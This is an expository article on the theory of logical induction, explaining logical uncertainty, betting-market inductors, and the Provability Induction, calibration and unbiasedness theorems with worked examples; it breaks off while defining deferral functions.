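# Logical induction's calibration guarantees and their practical reach

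## What a logical inductor is

Logical induction is a mathematical theory of how a reasoner with limited computing time can assign probabilities to claims it has not yet proved or disproved. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) sets out the theory. A logical inductor is any computable procedure that assigns probabilities to the sentences of a formal language, revises them day by day as new theorems arrive, and meets the condition that no fast betting strategy can win unlimited money from it at limited risk. The paper derives many properties from that condition, including calibration.

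### Logical uncertainty

The $10^{100}$th digit of π is far beyond the longest computed expansion, which runs to 314 trillion digits and took a single server nearly 110 days, according to Guinness World Records' *Pi-high computing achievement* (2026). Yuan (2016) points out in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* that most people, asked whether this digit is a 7, would answer with a probability of about 10%. The digit is not random, because the definition of π already fixes it. An answer of 10% still looks sensible, unlike 90%, even though mathematicians have not proved that π is normal in base 10, meaning that every digit and every block of digits turns up as often as it would by chance.

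Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about a claim that known axioms or a known program already settle, but that the reasoner has not had time to work out. For example, someone may not know whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even, but can find out by calculating for long enough. Uncertainty about a coin toss is different, because no amount of thought will reveal how an unseen coin landed. Programs can also face logical uncertainty. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) describes a program that can read another program's source code and must decide whether to cooperate with it. The code settles what the other program will do, but the first program may have to act before it has found a proof.

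The laws of probability don't allow a reasoner to be 10% sure of φ, the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Under one of these laws, if A implies B, then $\Pr(A) \le \Pr(B)$. If φ is true, then "1+1=2" implies φ, because in logic any statement implies a true one. A reasoner who obeys the law must therefore be at least as sure of φ as of 1+1=2. If φ is false, the same argument applied to its negation shows that the probability of φ must be 0.

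The problem affects every theorem. Yuan lists three axioms for coherent probabilities, meaning probabilities that agree with the logical relations between claims. A tautology gets probability 1, equivalent sentences get equal probabilities, and the probability of φ equals that of "φ and ψ" plus that of "φ and not ψ". If a reasoner takes the axioms of arithmetic as given, every theorem of arithmetic is equivalent to a tautology and so immediately gets probability 1, even if nobody has proved it yet.

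No program could produce such probabilities anyway. In *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) examined Gaifman and Snir's standard 1982 framework, in which every truth of arithmetic has probability 1. They showed that no formula of arithmetic can define such a probability function, so no program can compute one. If a formula could define it, "has probability 1" would define arithmetical truth within arithmetic, which Tarski proved impossible. When they rebuilt the framework on provability instead of truth, the probabilities became definable but were still not computable.

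An older fix, which Hacking proposed in 1967, is to require $\Pr(A) \le \Pr(B)$ only after someone has proved that A implies B. This removes the absurdity but doesn't settle the main question of what probability φ should have before there is a proof.

Logical induction loosens the usual argument for the probability laws, known as the Dutch book argument, in which a reasoner whose probabilities break the laws will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. This test is far too harsh for a reasoner with limited time. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, repeat the philosopher Ellery Eells's observation that a bookie can set up such bets by knowing just one logical fact the reasoner lacks. Their theory keeps the bets but considers only betting strategies that a reasonably fast program can produce, and it counts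 a strategy against the reasoner only if its winnings are unlimited.

### Theorems, prices and trades

Logical induction starts with a deductive process, a computable procedure that produces a growing finite set of theorems day by day, $D_1 \subseteq D_2 \subseteq D_3 \dots$, like a public database to which mathematicians submit machine-checked proofs. In Garrabrant and colleagues' usual example, $D_n$ contains every theorem that Peano arithmetic, the standard axiom system for the natural numbers, can prove in at most $n$ characters. Every theorem eventually appears, but those whose shortest proofs are long appear very late.

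The reasoner's opinions form a market, which is a computable sequence of belief states $\mathbb{P}_1, \mathbb{P}_2, \dots$, one per day. The number $\mathbb{P}_n(\varphi)$, between 0 and 1, is the price on day n of a share in φ. The share pays one dollar if φ is true and nothing if it is false. A price of 75 cents counts as a probability of 75%.

Prices are listed separately for each day to distinguish what the reasoner has worked out so far from what it could work out with more time. For example, most people know that "1+1 is even" is true, but they have to stop and count when the same sentence is written with a dozen or more ones.

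A trader is a strategy that buys and sells shares each day at the posted prices, after seeing all prices up to and including that day's. In symbols, its order on day n has the form

$$T_n = \xi_1\,(\varphi_1 - \mathbb{P}_n(\varphi_1)) + \dots + \xi_k\,(\varphi_k - \mathbb{P}_n(\varphi_k)),$$

where $\xi_i$ is the number of shares of $\varphi_i$ to buy, with a negative number for a sale, and each bracket stands for one share minus its price. Suppose that "1+1=2" costs 90 cents, "1+1≠2" costs 5 cents, and Goldbach's conjecture (every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes) costs 98 cents. A trader who knows some arithmetic and finds 98% too confident might buy four shares of the first, sell three of the second and sell one of the third. The order costs 3.60 − 0.15 − 0.98 = 2.47 dollars. At the day's own prices every order is worth exactly what it costs, so a trader gains only if later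 theorems or later prices show that the shares were mispriced.

The theory considers only efficiently computable traders, meaning those for which a single program writes out the order for each day n in a number of steps at most polynomial in n. Garrabrant and colleagues chose polynomial time largely for mathematical convenience. A tighter limit, such as a constant multiple of $n^2$ steps, would give what they call "dumber" inductors with better running times.

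### Exploitation and the criterion

Suppose a market prices "1+1=2" at 50 cents every day forever, and a trader buys one share a day. After n days the trader has spent n/2 dollars and holds n shares. The trader is n/2 dollars ahead if the sentence is true and n/2 dollars behind if it is false. Both outcomes remain possible until the deductive process releases "1+1=2" on some day t. From then on, only the first is possible, so the trader's net worth is n/2 dollars, which grows without bound. The most the trader ever risked losing was (t − 1)/2 dollars, a fixed amount.

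The general definition follows this pattern. Call a world any assignment of "true" and "false" to all sentences that respects "and", "or" and "not", and write $\mathcal{PC}(D_n)$ for the worlds in which everything released by day n is true. Each such world $\mathbb{W}$ puts a value on the trader's cash and shares. Collect these values over all days and all worlds still open on each day:

$$\Big\{\, \mathbb{W}\Big(\sum_{i \le n} T_i(\overline{\mathbb{P}})\Big) \;:\; n \ge 1,\ \mathbb{W} \in \mathcal{PC}(D_n) \Big\}.$$

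These are the plausible values of the trader's net worth. The trader exploits the market if they are bounded below but not above.

A trader with unlimited possible gains exploits the market only if its possible losses are limited. If the same trader buys one share a day, again at 50 cents, of a sentence that the axioms neither prove nor refute, its possible gain grows without limit, but so does its possible loss, because no theorem ever rules out the worlds in which the sentence is false. The trader is therefore gambling and does not exploit the market.

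A trader can exploit a market without owning a provable sentence. Suppose the axioms prove "φ or ψ" but neither φ nor ψ alone, and that φ costs 20 cents and ψ 30 cents. Ten shares of each cost five dollars. Once the deductive process has released "φ or ψ", at least one of φ and ψ is true in every remaining world, so the shares are worth at least ten dollars. If those prices persist, the trader can repeat the purchase forever.

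Under the logical induction criterion, a market is a logical inductor over a deductive process if no efficiently computable trader exploits it relative to that process. A trader can still make a lot of money from a logical inductor, as long as its total profit stays bounded or it risks unbounded losses.

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that for every deductive process, some computable sequence of belief states satisfies the criterion. A logical inductor therefore exists for Peano arithmetic and for any other theory whose axioms a program can list. They proved this by constructing one, an algorithm called LIA, but every theorem they derive from the criterion holds for all logical inductors.

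### Why traders must respond continuously to prices

Traders must meet one more condition, without which the existence theorem would fail. Since the market is itself a computation, sentences of arithmetic can describe its prices. One such sentence, χ, is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. A trader who buys χ whenever the price is below 50 cents and sells it otherwise would profit at every price the market could set. If χ costs 40 cents, it is true, so the trader buys a share for 40 cents that pays a dollar. If χ costs 50 cents or more, it is false, so the trader sells it and keeps the sale price.

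Garrabrant and colleagues rule out such traders by requiring the size of each order to depend continuously on prices. A permitted trader could buy one share of χ at 49 cents or less, sell one at 51 cents or more, and shift gradually from buying to selling in between. At exactly 50 cents it does nothing, and the market can set that price. More generally, if a continuous trader buys at one price and sells at another, it does neither at some price between them. Garrabrant and colleagues interpret the condition as a limit on how precisely a trader can respond to prices, since a small enough change in prices barely affects its orders.

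The construction of LIA relies on this fact. Roughly, the algorithm pools the efficiently computable traders into one large trader, adding more of them each day, and sets prices at which the pool would make no trades. In the discussion below Yuan's article, Oscar Cunningham explains that continuity lets one apply Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, by which a continuous map from a suitable space to itself has at least one fixed point, meaning a point it leaves unchanged. Here the space is the set of possible price lists, and the fixed point gives the prices that LIA sets.

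"Logical Induction" calls its algorithm's account of logical uncertainty "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". According to the paper, the algorithm wastes computing resources, and its good properties hold only in the limit or asymptotically, with poor bounds on how soon.

### Calibration

A forecaster is calibrated if, among the claims to which it gives a probability near p, a fraction near p are true. The term applies to a set of forecasts, so a single forecast, such as 10% for one possible value of the $10^{100}$th digit of π, is neither calibrated nor miscalibrated.

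In an invented example, four forecasters give probabilities for 100 claims, each of which says that a particular late digit of π is a 7. Ten of the claims are true. The last column measures accuracy by the mean squared error, the average squared gap between the probability and the truth (1 for true, 0 for false), so lower is better.

| Forecaster | Probability for the 10 true claims | Probability for the 90 false claims | Calibrated? | Mean squared error |
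|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 10% | Yes: 10 of the 100 claims at 10% are true | 0.09 |
| B | 100% | 0% | Yes: all claims at 100% are true, none at 0% | 0 |
| C | 80% | 20% | No: all claims at 80% are true, none at 20% | 0.04 |
| D | 50% | 50% | No: 10 of the 100 claims at 50% are true | 0.25 |

Calibration measures whether stated probabilities match frequencies, so a forecaster can be well calibrated while knowing very little about any single claim. A and B are both perfectly calibrated, but A cannot tell one digit from another, while B knows them all. C is miscalibrated but still more accurate than A, because it gives true claims higher probabilities than false ones, even though its probabilities are not extreme enough.

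Coherence is also separate from calibration. Suppose C forecasts the negation of each claim as well, giving it 20% where the claim got 80%, and 80% where the claim got 20%. Each pair sums to 100%, as logic requires, but C is as badly calibrated as before, because it has given 80% to 100 claims that are all true and 20% to another 100 that are all false. Forecasts can also be calibrated but incoherent. Suppose the first of two digits is a 7 and the second is not. A forecaster gives 100% to "the first digit is a 7" and one third to each of three other claims: that the first digit is not a 7, that the second is a 7, and that the second is not a 7. These forecasts are calibrated, because the claim given 100% is true and exactly one of the other three is true. But the probabilities of the two contradictory claims about the first digit sum to 133%.

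Calibration is also easy to fake. A forecaster whose 80% predictions have come true only 60 times in 100 can give 80% to another 100 claims that it knows to be true, bringing its record to 160 in 200, or 80%. Garrabrant and colleagues raise this problem and therefore also looked for a stronger property, unbiasedness, under which no efficient method can pick out a set of claims whose stated probabilities are predictably too high or too low.

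## Proofs that patterns are learned before the theorems are proved

The simplest predictable bias is underconfidence in a list of claims that are all true. Suppose a fast program prints only theorems, and a reasoner keeps giving them a probability of 60%. Anyone who has noticed the pattern knows that 60% is too low, even for theorems that nobody has proved yet. Garrabrant and colleagues showed that a logical inductor can't keep making this mistake forever.

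### Why being right in the limit is too little

A reasoner can easily end up, in the limit, giving probability 1 to exactly the provable sentences. It can start every sentence at probability 0, search through all possible proofs, and switch a sentence to 1 when it finds a proof. But its probabilities for unproved sentences are never useful, because they are all 0.

In 2012 Abram Demski published a more sophisticated algorithm, whose probabilities converge to a coherent limit. Coherence in the limit doesn't constrain the probabilities at any given stage. Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues point out in *Inductive Coherence* (2016) that an algorithm with this property could give a theorem arbitrary probabilities until it finds a proof. It could give 100% probability both to "this program outputs 0 on input 7" and to "this program outputs 1 on input 7" until it had run the program, at which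 point the probabilities are no longer needed. Demski also required stage n to give probability 1 to every theorem with a proof of length n or less, but this constrains a theorem's probability only once n reaches the length of its shortest proof.

### Provability Induction

The theorem called Provability Induction concerns what happens before the proof. Let $\varphi_1, \varphi_2, \dots$ be an efficiently computable sequence of theorems. Then for any logical inductor

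$$\lim_{n\to\infty} \mathbb{P}_n(\varphi_n) = 1.$$

If the axioms refute every sentence in the sequence, the limit is 0.

The formula concerns the price of the nth sentence on day n, which may be long before that sentence is proved. If the deductive process releases $\varphi_1$ on day 1, $\varphi_2$ on day 10, $\varphi_3$ on day 100 and so on, then $\varphi_{10}$ appears only on day one billion. The price of $\varphi_n$ on day n still approaches 1.

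The proof works by contradiction. Suppose the price of $\varphi_n$ on day n fell below $1-\varepsilon$ infinitely often, with ε equal to 10 cents, say. A trader could then repeat the following steps:

1. Wait for a day a on which $\varphi_a$ costs less than 90 cents, and buy one share.
2. Wait until the released theorems settle $\varphi_a$, so that the share is worth a dollar in every world still open.
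3. Start again.

Each round earns at least 10 cents. The trader holds at most one unsettled share at a time, so it is never more than 90 cents down. A round may take a very long time, but the definition of exploitation sets no deadline, so the trader's profits grow without bound at limited risk. The logical induction criterion forbids this, so the price on day n can fall below 90 cents only finitely often. The same argument works for every threshold below 1 dollar, so the price tends to 1 dollar. For refutable sentences, the trader sells instead of buying.

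This trader breaks two rules, which the full proof fixes. A trader's orders must vary continuously with the price, but this one's jump at 90 cents. The repaired trader buys its full amount when the price is at most $1-\varepsilon$, nothing when it is above $1-\varepsilon/2$, and a fraction in between. A trader must also produce each order in polynomial time, but checking whether the released theorems settle an old purchase could take much longer. On day n the repaired trader therefore runs each check for at most n steps and treats a share as unsettled until a check finishes. A slow check delays the next purchase but never makes the trader overspend.

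For every fast program that prints sentences, there is a trader that buys whatever the program prints. If the program prints only theorems, low prices would let this trader profit without limit. The trader does not need to understand the sentences, and nobody needs to know in advance that they are theorems. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematicians Ramanujan, who often stated results without proof, and Hardy, who tried to verify them. After verifying enough of Ramanujan's claims, Hardy can start to trust later ones, even when their proofs are far beyond him.

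### A program that outputs 0, 1 or 2

Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a very slow program, prg, which outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input. They suppose that the axioms cannot prove this in general, so the sentence "for every x, prg(x) is 0, 1 or 2" is true but unprovable. Each individual case is provable, because running prg on input n and recording the steps gives a proof. Consider the sequence

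$$\text{“prg}(n)=0 \ \text{ or } \ \text{prg}(n)=1 \ \text{ or } \ \text{prg}(n)=2\text{”}, \qquad n = 1, 2, 3, \dots$$

A computer can write down the nth sentence almost at once, however long prg would take to run. The sentences therefore form an efficiently computable sequence of theorems, so the price of the nth sentence on day n tends to 1 as n grows. If the deductive process doesn't finish running prg on input n until day f(n), then for large n the nth sentence has a price near 1 at least f(n) − n days earlier.

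Garrabrant and colleagues also proved that the probability a logical inductor assigns to an unprovable sentence always converges to a value below 1. The inductor therefore never approaches certainty in the unprovable general sentence, which states that the pattern holds for all inputs, even though it becomes nearly certain of each late case in advance. This limitation comes from computability, because no computable method with a coherent limit can approach certainty about every true generalisation of this kind.

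The same reasoning applies to the halting problem, the question of whether a given program ever stops. Turing proved that no program can answer it correctly in every case. Suppose a fast procedure lists programs that never stop, though the axioms may be unable to prove that they don't. The axioms can still refute "The nth program stops within f(n) steps" for any computable function f, because running the program for f(n) steps shows that the sentence is false. The probability that a logical inductor assigns to this sentence on day n tends to 0, even if f grows extremely fast. Garrabrant and colleagues draw a similar conclusion about the axioms themselves. If they are consistent, a logical inductor comes to assign a high probability to the deductive process staying free of contradiction for any specified period, however long.

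### What "timely" means

Garrabrant and colleagues say that a market assigns probabilities $p_1, p_2, \dots$ to an efficiently computable sequence $\varphi_1, \varphi_2, \dots$ in a timely manner if, for every ε > 0, there is a day N such that

$$|\mathbb{P}_n(\varphi_n) - p_n| < \varepsilon \quad \text{for all } n > N.$$

The $p_n$ must be efficiently computable, and in Provability Induction they all equal 1. The definition sets no limit on N, so a market with an N of one billion still counts as timely even though the price of $\varphi_n$ on day n may be badly wrong on each of the first billion days.

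The choice to check the nth sentence on the nth day is arbitrary up to a polynomial. If a fast program can print a sequence of theorems, another fast program can print every second member. The sequence $\varphi_2, \varphi_4, \varphi_6, \dots$ is therefore also efficiently computable, so the price of $\varphi_{2n}$ on day n tends to 1. The same holds for $\varphi_{n^2}$, so if day 1,000 is late enough, the price of the millionth sentence is already close to 1 on that day. Any polynomial works in place of $n^2$, though each gives a new sequence with its own N. The general argument fails for $\varphi_{2^n}$, because printing that sentence may take exponentially many steps.

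### Prices after day n

Provability Induction covers the price of $\varphi_n$ on day n, but by itself leaves open whether that price could collapse the next day. A second theorem, Persistence of Knowledge, excludes this for late sentences. It uses the fact that the price of every sentence in a logical inductor converges to some limit $\mathbb{P}_\infty(\varphi)$. If $\mathbb{P}_\infty(\varphi_n) - p_n$ tends to 0 for some efficiently computable probabilities $p_n$, then

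$$\lim_{n\to\infty}\ \sup_{m \ge n} |\mathbb{P}_m(\varphi_n) - p_n| = 0.$$

The supremum is the largest error in the price of $\varphi_n$ from day n onwards. For a sequence of theorems, every limiting price is 1, so when n is large, the price of $\varphi_n$ is near 1 on day n and stays there.

Both theorems require a fast program that can print the pattern of limiting prices, and for many sequences no such program is known. One example is the sequence of sentences "digit number Ack(n, n) of π is a 7", where Ack is the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that calculating these digits soon becomes infeasible. Each sentence is decidable, so its price converges to 0 or 1, but there is no known efficient way to tell which.

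Preemptive Learning applies even here. For any efficiently computable sequence of sentences,

$$\liminf_{n\to\infty} \mathbb{P}_n(\varphi_n) = \liminf_{n\to\infty}\ \sup_{m\ge n}\mathbb{P}_m(\varphi_n), \qquad \limsup_{n\to\infty} \mathbb{P}_n(\varphi_n) = \limsup_{n\to\infty}\ \inf_{m\ge n}\mathbb{P}_m(\varphi_n).$$

In the left-hand equation, the supremum is the highest price that $\varphi_n$ will have from day n onwards. If, for every large n, $\varphi_n$ reaches a price of at least p on day n or later, then its price on day n is already at least p, up to an error that vanishes as n grows. The right-hand equation gives the matching upper limit. Suppose each digit sentence is priced at 10% for a while before its price moves to 0 or 1. Its highest future price is then at least 10% and its lowest at most 10%, so its price on day n must tend to 10%. Whether the price ever settles at 10% is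 a separate question about pseudorandom sequences, whose truth values no efficient method can predict.

The trader behind Preemptive Learning buys $\varphi_n$ on day n if its price is low compared with its later price, and sells when the price has risen. After the sale it holds no shares, so its profit doesn't depend on whether $\varphi_n$ is true. The difficulty is that the trader can build up debt before it sells. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a trader that spends a dollar every day and can sell each day's purchase for two dollars, but has to wait until day 4n to sell what it bought on day n. By day n it has spent n dollars and recovered about n/2, so it is about n/2 dollars down. Every purchase eventually makes a profit, but the trader's debt grows without limit, so it does not exploit the market.

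"Logical Induction" solves this by scaling down new investments so that the total of unsettled ones never exceeds a fixed cap. This gives a general lemma that if an efficient method keeps finding investments that each guarantee a profit of at least a fixed fraction of the amount traded, the size of those investments must shrink to zero. The paper also uses this lemma for Persistence of Knowledge.

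### Logical relations between unsettled claims

Take the three possible outputs of prg separately. "prg(n) = 0" is true for some n and may be false for others, so Provability Induction gives no price for it. The three prices should still add up to 1, since exactly one of the outputs is correct. A trader can enforce this without knowing which one it is, as these invented prices show:

| Prices of "prg(n) = 0", "= 1" and "= 2" | Sum | Trader's order | Profit when prg(n) is known |
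|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 30 and 35 cents | $1.15 | Sell one share of each | 15 cents: it took in $1.15 and pays out $1 |
| 40, 25 and 20 cents | $0.85 | Buy one share of each | 15 cents: it paid $0.85 and collects $1 |
| 60, 25 and 15 cents | $1.00 | None | None |

If the sum stayed away from 1 on infinitely many days, this trader could repeat its trade and exploit the market. The same argument covers any fixed number k of efficiently computable sequences. If the axioms prove for every n that exactly one of $\varphi^1_n, \dots, \varphi^k_n$ is true, then

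$$\lim_{n\to\infty}\big(\mathbb{P}_n(\varphi^1_n) + \dots + \mathbb{P}_n(\varphi^k_n)\big) = 1.$$

The theorem constrains only the sum. Prices of 100, 0 and 0 cents would satisfy it even if the true output were 2.

Affine Coherence extends this to every linear relation that a fast program can write down. Let $A_n = c + \alpha_1\varphi_1 + \dots + \alpha_k\varphi_k$ be a combination of sentences, where the constant, the coefficients and the sentences may all change with n, provided that the sizes of c and the coefficients together never exceed a fixed bound. A world $\mathbb{W}$ gives $A_n$ a value by counting each true sentence as 1 and each false one as 0, and a list of prices gives it a value by putting in the prices. The theorem has two halves, which combine into one chain:

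$$\liminf_{n}\, \inf_{\mathbb{W}} \mathbb{W}(A_n) \le \liminf_{n}\, \mathbb{P}_\infty(A_n) \le \liminf_{n}\, \mathbb{P}_n(A_n) \le \limsup_{n}\, \mathbb{P}_n(A_n) \le \limsup_{n}\, \mathbb{P}_\infty(A_n) \le \limsup_{n}\, \sup_{\mathbb{W}} \mathbb{W}(A_n).$$

Here $\mathbb{W}$ ranges over the worlds consistent with all the axioms. The two ends are the lowest and highest values that $A_n$ can take in these worlds for large n. The limiting prices lie between them, and the prices on day n lie within the range set by the limiting prices. For prg, let $A_n$ be 1 minus the sum of the three sentences. It is worth 0 in every consistent world, so its price on day n tends to 0 and the sum of the three prices tends to 1. If $A_n = \varphi_n$ for a theorem $\varphi_n$, both ends equal 1, which gives Provability Induction.

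Inequalities work in the same way. If prg outputs 0 on every input where a second program, helper, returns an error, then on late days the price of "prg(n) = 0" is at least the price of "helper(n) returns an error", up to a vanishing amount. Garrabrant and colleagues also consider groups of seven sentences of which exactly three are true, but it is hard to tell which three. The seven prices eventually sum to about 3, so if one sentence is refuted, the prices of the others must rise to compensate.

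### Where the guarantees stop

Efficient computability requires that the sentences can be written down quickly, but deciding whether they are true may take any amount of time. This requirement still excludes some sequences of theorems. For each n, take either "digit Ack(n, n) of π is a 7" or its negation, whichever is true. Every sentence in this sequence is a theorem, so if a fast program could print the sequence, a logical inductor would learn to predict which of these digits are 7s. But printing it requires already knowing which digits are 7s, so Provability Induction does not apply.

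The theorems also concern sequences, and guarantee little about a single sentence. Repeating a theorem φ forever gives an efficiently computable sequence, so Provability Induction implies that the price of φ tends to 1. But a reasoner who waits for the proof before changing its mind achieves that too. A single sentence can belong to many informative sequences. For example, "prg(32) = 17" belongs to both "prg(n) = 17" and "prg(32) = n". However, the theorems constrain prices in each sequence only after some point N, which can differ between sequences, and this sentence may come before that point in all of them.

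All of these theorems still hold if a logical inductor makes finitely many errors, however large. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a logical inductor remains one after its prices are changed on finitely many days, for instance by setting every price to 0 on day 23. Any one trader can make only a bounded profit from finitely many bad days, which does not count as exploitation.

### The earlier method of inductive coherence

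Traders and markets are not the only way to get probabilities that run ahead of proof. In *Inductive Coherence*, Garrabrant and colleagues instead imposed three conditions directly on an algorithm's probabilities $\mathbb{P}_n$, for sequences that a program can print in polynomial time:

- The probability of a contradiction tends to 0.
- If each $\varphi_n$ provably implies $\varphi_{n+1}$, then $\mathbb{P}_n(\varphi_n)$ converges.
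- If the axioms prove for every n that exactly one of $\varphi_n$, $\psi_n$ and $\chi_n$ is true, their probabilities on day n come to sum to 1.

These conditions imply the conclusion of Provability Induction. If we group each theorem $\varphi_n$ with two copies of a contradiction, the axioms prove that exactly one of the three is true, so the sum of their probabilities tends to 1. The probabilities of the contradictions tend to 0, so the probability of $\varphi_n$ tends to 1. The conditions are also strictly stronger than coherence in the limit.

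To show that the conditions are achievable, Garrabrant and colleagues modified Demski's algorithm. At stage n, it draws $2^n$ random programs, runs each for $2^n$ steps and reads the output as a list of sentences. It accepts each list in turn unless a search through proofs of length up to $2^n$ finds a conflict with the axioms or with what it has already accepted. The probability of a sentence is the chance that the algorithm accepts it. A program that prints a given sequence of theorems $\varphi_1, \varphi_2, \ldots$ has a fixed length, so for large n it is almost certainly among those drawn. Its theorems can conflict only with lists that contradict the axioms, and for large n the search almost certainly rejects such lists. The algorithm therefore accepts $\varphi_n$ with a probability that tends to 1. Like LIA, it is computable but far too slow to use.

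Inductive coherence is too weak to give us reason to expect a probability of 10% for the claim that the $10^{100}$th digit of π is a 7, because it covers only logical relations and not how often similar claims are true. Garrabrant and colleagues did not yet know how to combine it with their separate work on such frequencies. The logical induction criterion implies both the three conditions of inductive coherence and theorems about frequencies.

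## Proofs that stated probabilities come to match frequencies of truth

Many lists of mathematical claims contain both true and false claims that no fast program can tell apart. Provability Induction does not determine prices for such lists, because it covers only lists whose claims are all true or all false. Garrabrant and colleagues proved further theorems that compare a logical inductor's prices on mixed lists with how often the claims are true.

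Each theorem concerns the price of $\varphi_n$ on day n, where $\varphi_1, \varphi_2, \dots$ is an efficiently computable sequence of decidable sentences. Because the sentences are decidable, every forecast has a right answer, written $\mathrm{Thm}(\varphi)$, which is 1 if the axioms prove φ and 0 if they refute it.

### Calibration within a band of prices

To check calibration near 80%, one can collect all the claims priced between, say, 75% and 85% and count how many are true. A trader cannot use a band with hard edges, because its orders must vary continuously with prices. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore give each claim a weight $w_i$ that is 0 outside the band, rises steadily over a small margin inside each edge, and is 1 in the middle. With a margin of one percentage point, a price of 75.5% gets a weight of one half, and every price from 76% to 84% gets full weight. After n days,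 the weighted frequency of truth in the band is

$$F_n = \frac{\sum_{i\le n} w_i\,\mathrm{Thm}(\varphi_i)}{\sum_{i\le n} w_i}.$$

The Recurring Calibration theorem applies to any band from a to b that the prices enter often enough for the total weight to be infinite. If $F_n$ converges, its limit lies between a and b. If it doesn't converge, it still has a limit point between a and b, a value it comes arbitrarily close to on infinitely many days.

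A calibrated forecaster can still ignore an obvious pattern. Suppose that on each day n, a forecaster assigns a probability of 10% to the claim "n is divisible by 10". One claim in ten is true, so the forecaster is perfectly calibrated, although anyone can tell whether the claim is true from the last digit of n.

The forecaster that padded a poor record at 80% with claims it knew to be true has a similar flaw. Its original 100 forecasts are 20 points too high, and the 100 it added are 20 points too low.

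### Unbiasedness under every efficient selection rule

Sorting the claims exposes both forecasters. A selection rule gives the nth claim a weight $w_n$ between 0 and 1, with an infinite total, so that it never runs out of claims. The rule must be one that a fast program can write down, and it may depend on the prices up to day n, provided that it does so continuously. It could select every claim, every tenth claim, or the claims priced above 50% (with a soft edge). On the selected claims, the market's bias after n days is the average gap between price and truth:

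$$\mathrm{Bias}_n = \frac{\sum_{i\le n} w_i\,\big(\mathbb{P}_i(\varphi_i) - \mathrm{Thm}(\varphi_i)\big)}{\sum_{i\le n} w_i}.$$

By the Recurring Unbiasedness theorem, 0 is a limit point of this bias for every permitted selection rule, so if the bias converges, it converges to 0. Garrabrant and colleagues add that the bias converges to 0 whenever the frequency of truth among the selected claims converges.

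The forecaster who gives 10% to "n is divisible by 10" fails this test. If the rule selects the days that end in 0, every selected claim is true, and the bias stays at −90 points. If it selects all the other days, the bias is +10 points. The padding trick also fails if a fast program supplied the padding, because the same program can then select it. A logical inductor has to pass the test for every such rule.

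Rules that depend on prices also matter, because errors in different probability ranges can cancel. A forecaster could give 30% to claims that are all true and 70% to an equal number that are all false. The average price and the frequency of truth would then both be 50%, so the overall bias would be zero. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026), which studies an idealised predictor of sequences, makes the same point and addresses the problem by concentrating the weights on one range.

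The same step turns Recurring Unbiasedness into Recurring Calibration. With the weights of a price band from a to b, the average price of the selected claims must lie between a and b. The frequency of truth equals that average minus the bias, so on days when the bias is close to 0, the frequency is in the band or very near it.

### The trader behind recurring unbiasedness

Suppose the theorem failed because, from some day on, the prices of the selected claims were always at least 20 points too low on average. A trader could start on day 99 and buy a thousandth of a share in each selected claim until it had bought one share in total. If the rule selects every claim, this takes 1,000 days and ends on day 1,098.

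Someone who had bought one full share of every claim up to day 1,098 would be ahead by at least 0.2 × 1,098, or about 220 dollars. The 98 claims before the trader started contributed at most a dollar each, so the other 1,000 contributed at least 121 dollars. The trader holds a thousandth of a share of each of those 1,000 claims and therefore gains at least 12 cents.

In the full proof, one such trader starts on every day k beyond some point. If the prices are always at least 2ε too low on average, the trader that starts on day k buys ε/(1+k) shares of each fully weighted claim. Traders that start later make smaller purchases over a longer run, which limits the effect of the claims they missed. Each run trades one share in total and gains at least ε. But no efficient method can keep finding investments of a fixed size with a guaranteed rate of profit against a logical inductor, so the prices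 cannot stay too low forever. The same argument with selling in place of buying shows that they cannot stay too high.

The bias therefore cannot stay more than a fixed amount above or below 0 forever. Its steps also shrink, because one more claim barely changes an average over many. So if the bias keeps moving between negative and positive values, it must pass close to 0 each time, which makes 0 a limit point.

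The argument works only if the mispricing persists. If the bias is sometimes −20 points and sometimes +20, a run of purchases may end just after a long series of false claims and lose money. The trader cannot avoid this by choosing a better time to stop, because the claims it holds may settle long after the run ends.

### Why good forecasts can look badly calibrated

Garrabrant and colleagues give an example in which even sensible prices produce a bias that never converges. Their sequence, called "clusters", consists of groups of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 claims and so on. Every claim in the kth group states that the Ack(k, k)th digit of π is even, where Ack is the Ackermann function, so the claims in a group are either all true or all false. A reasoner who cannot predict these digits should assign each late claim a probability of 50%.

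Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that the groups are alternately true and false, starting with true:

| Groups completed | Claims so far | True claims so far | Frequency of truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 11 | 1 | 9% |
| 3 | 111 | 101 | 91% |
| 4 | 1,111 | 101 | 9% |
| 5 | 11,111 | 10,101 | 91% |

The latest group always makes up about 90% of all the claims so far, so a constant forecast of 50% seems far too low after every true group and far too high after every false one. The frequency of truth equals 50% only on days 2, 20, 202, 2,020, 20,202 and so on, each about ten times later than the last. From the fourth group on, the frequency is within ten points of 50% on only about 8% of days.

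If the groups strictly alternated between true and false, a fast program could select the odd-numbered groups, all of which are true, and a logical inductor would learn to assign them probabilities near 100%. In the intended example, the groups switch irregularly, and no efficient rule can predict the switches. The swings are then less regular, but they never die out, because each new group is nine times as large as all the earlier ones combined.

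Recurring Unbiasedness holds here despite the swings. With every price at 50%, the bias in the table is exactly 0 on days 2, 20, 202 and so on, so 0 is a limit point. But a limit point at 0 doesn't restrict how far apart such days are or how large the bias can be between them. It also doesn't help anyone recognise such a day at the time, because on day 20,202 the forecaster's average price is known but there may be no way to work out how many of the claims are true.

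Conditioning each claim's probability on how the earlier claims turned out might correct for the shared truth values. Once the first claim in a group is known to be true, for instance, the rest are certain. Garrabrant and colleagues explain that they did not do this because they usually want a claim's unconditional probability. To recover it, a reasoner would have to combine the conditional probabilities for all $2^{n-1}$ ways the earlier n − 1 claims could turn out, and exponentially many small errors would make the answer useless.

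### Unbiasedness from feedback

The bias does converge to 0 if a fast program can settle each selected claim before the next one comes up. To state this condition, Garrabrant and colleagues use a deferral function, which is a function f with two properties:

- f(n) is always greater than n.
- A program can compute f(n) in a number of steps at most polynomial in f(n).

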